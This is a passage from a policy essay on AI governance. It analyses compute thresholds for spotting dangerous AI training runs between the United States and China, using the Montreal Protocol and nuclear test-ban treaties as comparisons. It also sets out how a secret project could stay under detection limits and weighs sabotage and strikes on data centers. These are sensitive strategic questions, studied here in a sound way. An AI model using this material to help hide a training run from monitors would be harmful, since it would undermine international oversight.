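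The two kinds of threshold diverge quickly. Suppose both start at 5 × 10^26 FLOP. After two years at r = 3, the threshold for a fixed capability falls to 5.6 × 10^25 FLOP. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, the threshold that tracks the leader rises to 1.25 × 10^28 FLOP over the same period, 225 times higher than the first.

The EU's AI Act has elements of both a fixed and a moving capability target. Under the Act, the European Commission must update the threshold to account for developments such as "algorithmic improvements", which would mean lowering it if the aim were to catch a fixed capability. But the Act defines the relevant capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Heim and Koessler read this as a moving target, so the threshold would have to follow the frontier.

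A state needs a rising threshold if it mainly fears losing a race, and a falling one if it fears any project above a certain capability. A government that adopted MAIM would probably fear both and need both thresholds.

### Running into the detection floor

A falling line eventually reaches the size at which outsiders lose sight of data centers, roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. At 16-bit precision and 40 percent utilization, that many chips perform about 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. If a dangerous run takes C FLOP today, it will fit under the floor after:

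years = ln(C / 3.4 × 10^25) / ln(r)

Nobody knows C, so the middle row of the table assumes 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about what Grok 4 took to train. The other rows show how the results change if C is higher or lower.

| Assumed FLOP for a dangerous run today | r = 3 | r = 6 | r = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^25 | 4 months | 2.5 months | 1 month |
| 5 × 10^26 | 2.4 years | 1.5 years | 8 months |
| 5 × 10^27 | 4.5 years | 2.8 years | 15 months |

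The last column probably overstates the danger from a capability that nobody has reached yet, because the sixtyfold estimate describes followers who can copy the leaders. Other simplifications make the table too optimistic. A secret project could train for a year instead of 100 days, which would cut the 2.4 years in the middle row to 15 months. More efficient chips would also let a 10 MW site do more computation, and if computation per watt improves by a factor of 1.26 a year, the 2.4 years becomes 2.0.

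Better detection would add some time. If intelligence agencies could reliably find sites with 1,000 H100-equivalents, each figure would increase by 25 months at r = 3, but by less than seven months at r = 60.

Koopmanschap and Barten call the threshold at which an enforcement policy stops working the "enforcement breaking point". They examined three tasks under an agreement: preventing misuse of monitored chips, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. They expect finding hidden chips to fail first. Inspectors can check monitored chips individually, so a lower threshold makes their work more expensive but not necessarily less effective. Chip tracking could suffer if a very low threshold made small secret chip factories worthwhile, but those factories would still be easier to find than the data centers they supplied. A state that relies on the threat of sabotage, without inspectors, depends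 heavily on finding hidden chips.

Scher and Thiergart conclude that monitoring must either expand over time or cover a large amount of compute from the start. Scher and colleagues take the second approach, but 10,000 H100s could reach their 10^24 FLOP limit within days. A threshold low enough to avoid repeated reductions would therefore start below what outsiders can monitor.

If efficiency kept improving at the same rate, the dangerous run in the middle row would eventually need only one H100 running for a year. Reaching that point would take nearly ten years at r = 3 and six at r = 6. Gains may well slow before then, since small runs seem to benefit less from new algorithms. Scher and colleagues still warn that ordinary consumer computers could become dangerous. They doubt governments could monitor these computers and think it would be wrong to try.

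### Four ways to move a line

A government or treaty could update a threshold in several ways, each of which gives a rival something to exploit.

| Design | Who sets the new value | What data it needs | How a rival could exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed timetable | Negotiators, once | A forecast of efficiency gains | Use secret methods that improve faster than the forecast |
| Periodic review | A technical body, subject to government vetoes | Declared training runs and tests of the models | Veto a reduction, or keep its best methods out of declared runs |
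| Index of measured capability | Whoever designs and runs the tests | Scores and training compute for many models | Make models underperform, or withhold the best ones |
| Share of the largest run | In effect, the leading developer | The size of the largest run anywhere | Raise the line with a bigger run, or hide its own largest run |

A fixed timetable is the easiest to announce, and companies can plan around it, but any error in the assumed value of r compounds. If the timetable assumes r = 3 and the real figure is 10, the threshold will be 11 times too high after two years. If the real figure is 2, the threshold will be less than half as high as it should be and will prohibit harmless projects. Developers would also have a reason to rush their largest runs before each reduction. Finke sees a similar problem with agreements that expire on a fixed date, because developers could spend the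 final months preparing to expand.

Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a technical body would review the thresholds. If delay would pose a security risk, the body's director-general could change them immediately for thirty days. To last longer, the change would need approval from an executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, each with a veto. The body would draw its evidence from the training runs that developers had to report and from tests of the resulting models.

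The veto is the weak point because an emergency reduction would lapse after a month if Washington and Beijing disagreed, and the higher threshold would return. Negotiators could reverse the default, so that the threshold fell on schedule unless both governments agreed to keep it. Neither country could then block a reduction alone, but either could insist on one that the other considered unnecessary.

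An index would follow the evidence more directly. Ho and colleagues describe two suitable measurements: how much less compute developers need for a given capability, and how much more capability they get from the same compute. But their data on starting models covered too narrow a range of training compute to show whether the rate of improvement depends on the size of the run. This is a serious gap for a regulator trying to estimate what a hidden 10 MW site could do.

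Heim and Koessler point out that small changes in a prompt can change the results of a capability test, and that it is difficult to prove that a model lacks an ability. An index also gives no advance warning, because it shows that a dangerous capability takes less compute to reach only after someone has trained a model that reaches it with less. For advance warning, its users would have to track a milder capability and assume that the compute needed for the dangerous one falls at the same rate.

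A relative limit works better for choosing which projects to watch than for banning them. A ban on training runs more than twice the size of the largest so far would let a developer keep doubling the size of its runs without ever breaking the rule. But an intelligence agency could examine its rival's ten largest clusters. The number of sites would stay constant as the industry grew, and the agency could rank clusters from outside more easily than it could rank training runs. It would still miss a small site with unusually good algorithms.

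### What a moving line costs

A falling threshold can outlaw data centers that were legal when their owners built them. If a government set its trigger at 33,000 H100s, enough for a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP, and cut it to a third each year, a new site with 20,000 H100s would exceed it in less than six months. Finke notes that the fastest planned gigawatt-scale data center will take 12 months to build, so a site could become a target before it opened.

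Exempting older sites would defeat the purpose of lowering the threshold, because their chips can run the new algorithms too. The owners could remove chips or accept inspections, but a rival government would have to impose that burden on its own companies every time the threshold fell. It would have much less reason to comply with a falling threshold than with a single limit its companies could plan for.

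Each reduction could also look like a new demand. Lowering the threshold step by step resembles the salami slicing that Delaney described, except that the threatening state makes the small moves. A rival that gives way once might expect the demands to continue. Publishing the whole schedule in advance would ease this suspicion, but it would commit the threatening state to its forecast.

The two governments would also have to agree, each time they revised the threshold, on how much algorithms had improved, even though some of the best evidence is secret. A company that discovered a way to train models with a tenth of the compute would have strong reasons to keep it secret, since disclosure would help its competitors and lower its own limit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the researcher Hooker's criticism that hard-coded thresholds are "shortsighted" because the relationship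 between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". Flexible thresholds answer only part of this criticism, because whoever adjusts them still has to know how that relationship has changed.

### How the Montreal Protocol adjusts its limits

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, shows that governments can agree to keep tightening a limit. The original text required developed countries to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 the parties agreed to end that use by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline to 1996.

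The protocol makes this easier by separating adjustments from amendments. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it, but tightening the limit on a listed chemical requires only an adjustment, which binds every party without ratification. The parties seek consensus first. If they can't reach it, a two-thirds majority can decide, provided it includes majorities of both the developing and the developed countries. Expert panels review the evidence at least every four years.

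An AI agreement could borrow the distinction by specifying in advance which numbers may change without a new treaty. The voting rule would be much harder to copy. If the United States and China were the only members, a two-thirds majority would require both, so each would have a veto. If other countries joined, neither power would be likely to let them outvote it on a matter it considered vital to its survival.

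The ozone timetable would also be far too slow. In four years, the compute needed for a given capability would fall 81-fold at r = 3 and about 1,300-fold at r = 6. Even an adjustment takes about a year, because countries must receive the proposal six months before the meeting and the change normally takes effect six months after formal notice. Heim and Koessler recommend that regulators reconsider compute thresholds at least every couple of months.

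CFCs were easier to limit in other ways. Companies developed substitutes, so countries could give up the chemicals without giving up refrigerators. Tightening the limit also never made a violation easier to hide from scientists, who could measure CFCs in the air but can't detect a secret training run that way.

The protocol also gives each chemical a weight, its ozone-depleting potential, which the parties can revise. An AI agreement could keep its limit at 10^26 operations and count each operation as three if algorithms had become three times as efficient. A constant limit might be easier to defend in public, but the two governments would still have to agree on the weight.

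### Slowing the fall by restricting research

Governments could instead try to slow the algorithmic progress that forces the threshold down. In the earlier example with a 5 × 10^26 FLOP run, cutting the yearly factor from 3 to 1.5 would mean the threshold reaches the detection floor after 6.6 years instead of 2.4. Koopmanschap and Barten leave to future work the question of how much research bans could slow the decline.

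Limiting compute would not be enough by itself. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated the compute used in the experiments that introduced 36 pretraining innovations found in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of the innovations would still have been possible if nobody had been allowed more than eight H100s. The experiments in the original Transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which one H100 could now complete in little more than a day.

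These estimates leave out failed experiments and much of the later testing at larger scale, so the research took more compute than estimated. But researchers facing a limit would probably use their chips more carefully. Barnett counted innovations without measuring how much each one helped, so the half that needed more hardware might account for most of the gains. The compute used to develop new ideas is also growing. If the trends continued to 2028, a typical innovation would need about 1,000 H100s, and limits near that level might then slow progress.

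Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict the research itself. Their draft treaty would restrict research on methods that make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, on distributed training that could escape monitoring, and on the design and manufacture of better AI chips. A division of the technical body would decide which projects to prohibit and which to allow under supervision. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars, could continue.

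They worry about single large advances as well as the average rate of progress. They cite an estimate that the Transformer cut the compute needed for training by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of progress at r = 3. Another advance like that could make a threshold obsolete before reviewers noticed. They also worry that approaches other than deep learning might need very few chips.

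To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organizations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because few people do the most important work. They estimate that the top AI companies have roughly 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to frontier development. Barnett adds that a government would struggle to recruit many of them for a secret project without anyone noticing.

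But researchers could move to a country that refuses to cooperate, and governments may not open classified programs to inspectors. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a few people with ordinary hardware might escape detection. A ban would also remove one clue to secret projects. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. If every country had agreed to stop publishing on AI algorithms, a lack of papers would not show whether a country was complying or cheating.

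The reporting rules create another difficulty because researchers who accidentally made a prohibited discovery would have to report it to the technical body, which would pass everything it received to both Washington and Beijing. An American company that found a much cheaper way to train models would be giving it to China. The company might prefer not to report the discovery, and the US government might quietly agree.

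Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is controversial and "normally a bad idea". Dangerous research is hard to separate from useful research, because a better training method could improve both a medical model and a general one. Restrictions might also face a constitutional challenge in the United States. US atomic energy law treats some nuclear weapons information as secret from the moment anyone creates it, but courts have not settled whether this violates free speech. The government dropped a 1979 case against the magazine *The Progressive* before the Supreme Court could rule.

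Governments could also misuse the power to track scientists and punish them for their research. Scher and colleagues reply that safeguards could limit abuse, and that a superintelligence controlled by a few people would threaten freedom more. This argument will persuade only readers who already think superintelligence is likely without a ban.

All these checks focus on people. Barnett warns that restrictions on human researchers will be far less effective if AI systems can do the research themselves. A research ban would then be weakest against fully automated AI research, the project that Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter.

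## What response a compute reading could justify

Without inspectors or a research ban, a government has only its estimates of a rival's chips and megawatts to act on. When a site crosses the threshold the government has set, it could have its intelligence agencies look more closely, demand an explanation or an inspection, or sabotage the site. Mistaken sabotage does far more harm than an unnecessary satellite image, so each response needs a different standard of evidence.

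### How sure a government has to be

A response is worthwhile on average if it costs less than the harm it is likely to prevent. The chance that the site is a bid for dominance therefore has to exceed:

cost of the response / (harm of a successful bid × share of that harm the response would prevent)

The table sets the harm of a successful bid at 100. The other values are illustrative. The harm of responding includes the risk of retaliation, which exists even if the suspicion is correct.

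| Response | Cost | Share of harm prevented | Chance of a bid needed | Mistakes a government could accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect more intelligence | 0.1 | 10% | 1% | 99 in 100 |
| Demand an explanation or inspection | 1 | 10% | 10% | 90 in 100 |
| Covert cyberattack | 10 | 20% | 50% | 50 in 100 |
| Missile strike | 60 | 70% | 86% | 14 in 100 |

Leaders could easily disagree about these values. One who rated the harm from a missile strike at 10 instead of 60 would attack a flagged site with a 14 percent chance of being a real bid, as in the earlier example of false alarms. But someone who shares Abecassis's doubts about sabotage might expect a strike to prevent only half the harm from a real bid. In that case, no evidence could justify a strike if its own harm was rated at 60.

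Even the mild responses have drawbacks. Analysts who investigate every 100 MW site have less time for the suspicious ones. Demanding an explanation reveals to the rival what foreign agencies have noticed, and if nine out of ten demands prove unfounded, the rival may also ignore the one that is justified.

### A new 1 GW site

Suppose American analysts find a new data center in China whose cooling equipment suggests 1 GW of IT power. They also know how far construction has got. If the power estimate is within a factor of 1.4 and the chips could be anything from those at Horinger to those at Abilene, the site will hold between 340,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents. At 16-bit precision and 40 percent utilization, it could complete a 10^27 FLOP training run in 17 to 86 days, but the analysts don't know whether anyone plans such a run.

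The same reading would mean less to a Chinese analyst looking at the United States. Kyle Chan wrote in testimony to a House committee that American data centers are reaching gigawatt scale with hundreds of thousands of AI chips. A 1 GW site with Abilene's chips would hold less than 9 percent of the American stock at the end of 2025. In China, a 1 GW site would hold 17 percent of the country's usable compute with Horinger's chips and 44 percent with Abilene's. Shares that large are a good reason for American analysts to investigate, although a cloud company might also concentrate scarce chips in one place.

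A state that saw a rival start building a new data center would probably have time to respond before training began. Huawei's first building at Horinger began operating about 20 months after crews started clearing the land, and a site can't be used for training until it has power and chips. The warning would be much shorter if the rival converted an existing commercial site.

Additional evidence can quickly raise the estimated chance of a bid. In the earlier peacetime example, that chance was 1.6 percent. If a new piece of evidence is ten times as likely to appear when the site is a bid as when it is not, the odds rise tenfold and the chance becomes 14 percent. A second such piece raises it to 62 percent and a third to 94 percent, provided the pieces are independent.

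Evidence from outside a project will rarely be that strong. Governments refuse inspections for many reasons, including ordinary military secrecy. If a state with something to hide is only twice as likely to refuse as one without, a refusal raises the chance that the state is hiding something from 1.6 to about 3 percent. A report from an engineer inside the project could be much stronger evidence, unless the engineer was lying or was repeating a rumor that had also reached the other sources.

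| What the analysts know | Response it supports |
|---|---|
| The site's size, location and stage of construction | More frequent satellite images, a search for missing chips and an effort to identify the users |
| The site is receiving a large share of the country's new chips and has no known customers | A private question through diplomats |
| The rival gives no credible answer, and cloud companies are moving chips and leading researchers to the site | A formal demand for inspection, and preparations for a cyberattack |
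| A reliable insider reports fully automated AI research, and intercepted messages confirm it independently | Under MAIM, a covert cyberattack |
| Inspectors find that the chips are serving customers | Routine monitoring and repeat visits, because the operator could switch to training |

A missile strike would require more evidence than a cyberattack. Leaders would also want reason to believe that the project was close to success, that milder sabotage had failed and that destroying this one site would matter.

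The compute reading alone supports only the responses in the first row. It becomes more informative when it changes suddenly. For instance, if several Chinese cloud companies cut off their customers in the same week, that would be evidence that chips were moving to a new use. The channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in 2026 for serious AI incidents might be a suitable place to ask why.

### Three inspections or seven

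While negotiating a comprehensive nuclear test ban, the United States and the Soviet Union argued for years over how many ambiguous seismic readings inspectors could check on site. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of some suspicious events. According to Time's *Test Ban Chronology*, Moscow offered three visits a year in August 1960, when Washington was asking for 20. Moscow withdrew the offer in November 1961, saying that the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies". By February 1963 Washington had come down to seven, and Moscow said it might accept two or three.

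They never closed the gap. A 2026 article in War on the Rocks, an online defense magazine, points out that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government could accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. Even within the Kennedy administration, officials disagreed over how many inspections were necessary, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, an official American record. Disputes over how the inspections would work were also an obstacle, and a National Academies history traces them back to the start of the talks in 1958. The treaty that the two countries signed in 1963 did not cover underground tests.

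A quota of three or seven inspections would also be small for data centers. If inspectors chose at random among 60 large sites, three visits would have a 5 percent chance of including the one that mattered, and seven about a 12 percent chance. Good intelligence would improve those odds, but each visit would also let inspectors see inside a site that may serve the military.

### When 150 kilotons looked like 300

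Under the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union had to judge whether each other's underground explosions exceeded 150 kilotons. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty*, which sets out the skeptics' case, reports that estimates of Soviet yields were uncertain by a factor of two. A legal test of 150 kilotons could occasionally be measured as 300, and by the same logic an illegal test of 300 kilotons could appear to be within the limit.

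Random error was only part of the problem. Seismologists calculated an explosion's yield from the size of its seismic waves, using a relation of this form:

seismic magnitude = a + b × log10(yield in kilotons)

The constant a depends on the rock. The rock under the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan carried seismic waves more strongly than the rock under Nevada, so an analyst who used Nevada's value would overestimate the yield of every Soviet test. If b is 0.75, an error of 0.3 in a inflates the estimated yield 2.5-fold, and a 150-kiloton test looks like one of about 380 kilotons. Evernden and Marsh (1987) concluded in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* that ignoring such differences had led to false claims of Soviet cheating. An analyst who assumed that Horinger used Abilene's chips would similarly overestimate its compute by a factor of 2.6, and more satellite images would not correct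 the error.

OTA, then the US Congress's office for assessing technology, separately assessed how small an explosion seismologists could detect and how accurately they could measure its yield. It also examined how much seismic stations inside the monitored country would help. A compute trigger raises the same questions of detection and measurement. Analysts can find nearly every 1 GW site and still be very uncertain about how much computation a site has done. In the earlier example of a site with roughly 10,000 H100s, the highest estimate of total FLOP was nearly 15 times the lowest, a much wider range than seismologists had for yield.

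The US government called Soviet violations of the treaty "likely", and ratification stalled for years, partly because American officials disagreed. But nobody proposed bombing the Soviet test site over a magnitude reading. Eventually each country let the other measure an explosion at its test site. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits these joint experiments with the treaty's ratification in December 1990, and says the treaty was the first under which the two countries agreed to share data from their testing programs. The disputed readings had been grounds for complaints and negotiations, and access to the test sites did more to settle the dispute than further argument about readings taken from far away.

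### Declaring large runs in advance

The War on the Rocks article considers an agreement that would give the United States and China this kind of access for AI. Each country would declare training runs above a certain amount of computation before starting them, and larger runs would be illegal unless the country had declared them and allowed monitoring. Data center operators would keep tamper-evident records. A joint technical body would compare reports from those records with chip inventories and request access to a site if they didn't match. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counted as a serious breach and what would follow from one.

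The agreement would provide warning without limiting what either country could build. It would also make a compute reading easier to interpret. American analysts who saw a busy 1 GW site could check whether China had declared a run there, which is easier than determining whether the run was a bid for dominance. An undeclared run would justify a demand for access, but it wouldn't prove that China was seeking dominance, because a company might have miscounted its FLOP or split a run in a way the rules didn't anticipate.

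War on the Rocks offers this as a way to think through verification and doesn't claim that the two governments want it. To want it, both would have to value protection against surprise more than the chance to surprise the other. A country that expected a small lead to become permanent would have little reason to warn the other about it.

The larger difficulty is that monitoring exposes secrets. To confirm that a run stayed below the threshold, a monitor might want to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are running. The same information could also reveal how quickly the country can mobilize compute, where the bottlenecks are, which sites do national security work and how a leading laboratory trains its models. Revealing this would be especially dangerous under MAIM, because a rival could use its knowledge of the bottlenecks to choose what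 to sabotage.

One remedy is for a chip to produce a cryptographic certificate that a run was below the limit, without revealing the training method. The inspected country could check exactly what data left the site. The article concedes that it is conjecture whether this would work against a determined government. A large number of certificates might also reveal a lot. Their timing could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and better AI tools would let a monitor combine them with satellite images, hiring records and power data. Governments would also have to worry about what future tools could extract from data they had already handed over.

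If negotiators reduce access to protect secrets, more uncertainty remains, which domestic opponents can use to demand more intrusive checks. The article's central claim is that progress on one of these problems can make another worse. That seems right for monitoring in general, but the effect should be smaller for a chip count than for a system that examines what every chip is running.

### Attacking before the capability exists

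Some governments might decide that they can't wait for declarations or informants, because by the time there is clear evidence of a dangerous capability, the rival may already have a finished model. Destroying the data center would then achieve much less, because copies of the weights could be anywhere. An attack on a half-built site would kill fewer people and probably cause a longer delay. *Superintelligence Strategy* anticipates that if milder sabotage failed, some leaders would consider attacking data centers, because they would think it worse to let one actor risk dominating or destroying the world.

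This argument depends on how quickly the final stage goes. Delaney thinks very rapid progress could take a rival by surprise. A government that expected the final stage to take weeks would have the best reason to act on compute alone.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) criticized MAIM soon after its publication in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary for the think tank RAND. A later essay by one of the three, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, restates their main objections. The first is that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. The second is that intelligence about the other side's progress would probably be too unreliable to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to attack.

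A compute trigger would supply a threshold but would not improve the intelligence on rival projects. Attacking a site on the day it reached 1 GW would be premature in most cases, since the site might never host a bid, and even a real bid could need months of experiments. The objection about targets is strongest for a Chinese attack on the United States, where destroying one 1 GW site would leave more than 90 percent of the country's compute intact. Destroying a site of that size in China could remove a much larger share of its compute, but the United States would then face a nuclear power with strong reason to retaliate. A cyberattack might need to disable fewer machines, but the damage would also be easier to repair.

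Attacking early might still look rational to both governments. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), by another RAND analyst, models the race as a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. When the United States and China play it once, both choose sabotage, even though both would grow fastest by cooperating. Real governments deal with each other repeatedly and can punish a betrayal later, so the one-round game probably exaggerates the incentive to sabotage. But a government that believed the first superintelligence would decide everything might not expect a later round in which it could be punished.

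Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose making the AI ecosystem more resilient to reduce the temptation to strike first. They draw on the Cold War idea that a first strike is less attractive when the target's forces can survive it. Resilience would make an early attack on a single site less useful. But it could backfire if a rival saw the new defenses as preparation for a bid for dominance.

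### What Washington would need to know

CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by the former White House official Jacob Stokes, recommends that the US government develop a technically sophisticated way to track both the inputs to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would include compute, and key performance thresholds for advanced systems. It also recommends a scenario exercise to rehearse when and how the government might block a Chinese AGI project. The recommendations don't specify a number of chips or megawatts that would justify intervention.

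Tracking performance as well as inputs makes sense, but performance is harder to observe from abroad, and Stokes concedes that AGI may not emerge as a discrete or observable event. He also argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would have to apply it to useful tasks at a reasonable cost. An American president would therefore need evidence of what China could do with a system, as well as how close China was to having it.

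At an event about the study, Stokes said that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and others should begin assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such measures, according to Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures*, which relays the South China Morning Post. A compute reading would be a small part of that intelligence. In *Infinite Potential*, an exercise that RAND ran six times, participants playing senior American officials started with intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to achieve AGI within 12 months, and a satellite image of a new data center would not have shown them that decision or its deadline.

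The study also describes a series of escalating responses. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes Stokes as writing that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation" and that missiles and bombs would be the most dangerous option. Iran struck Amazon data centers in the Gulf in March 2026, but this happened during an ongoing war and involved no compute threshold.

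Chinese state media treated the study as a sign of where American policy might go. Global Times' *Military strikes on China's data centers* called talk of using force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism" and stressed CNAS's closeness to official Washington. It warned that the global digital order would collapse once any country's supercomputers, chip plants or power grids could be labeled a strategic threat. The editorial suggests how Beijing might receive an American threat based on the size of a data center, though it isn't a government statement.
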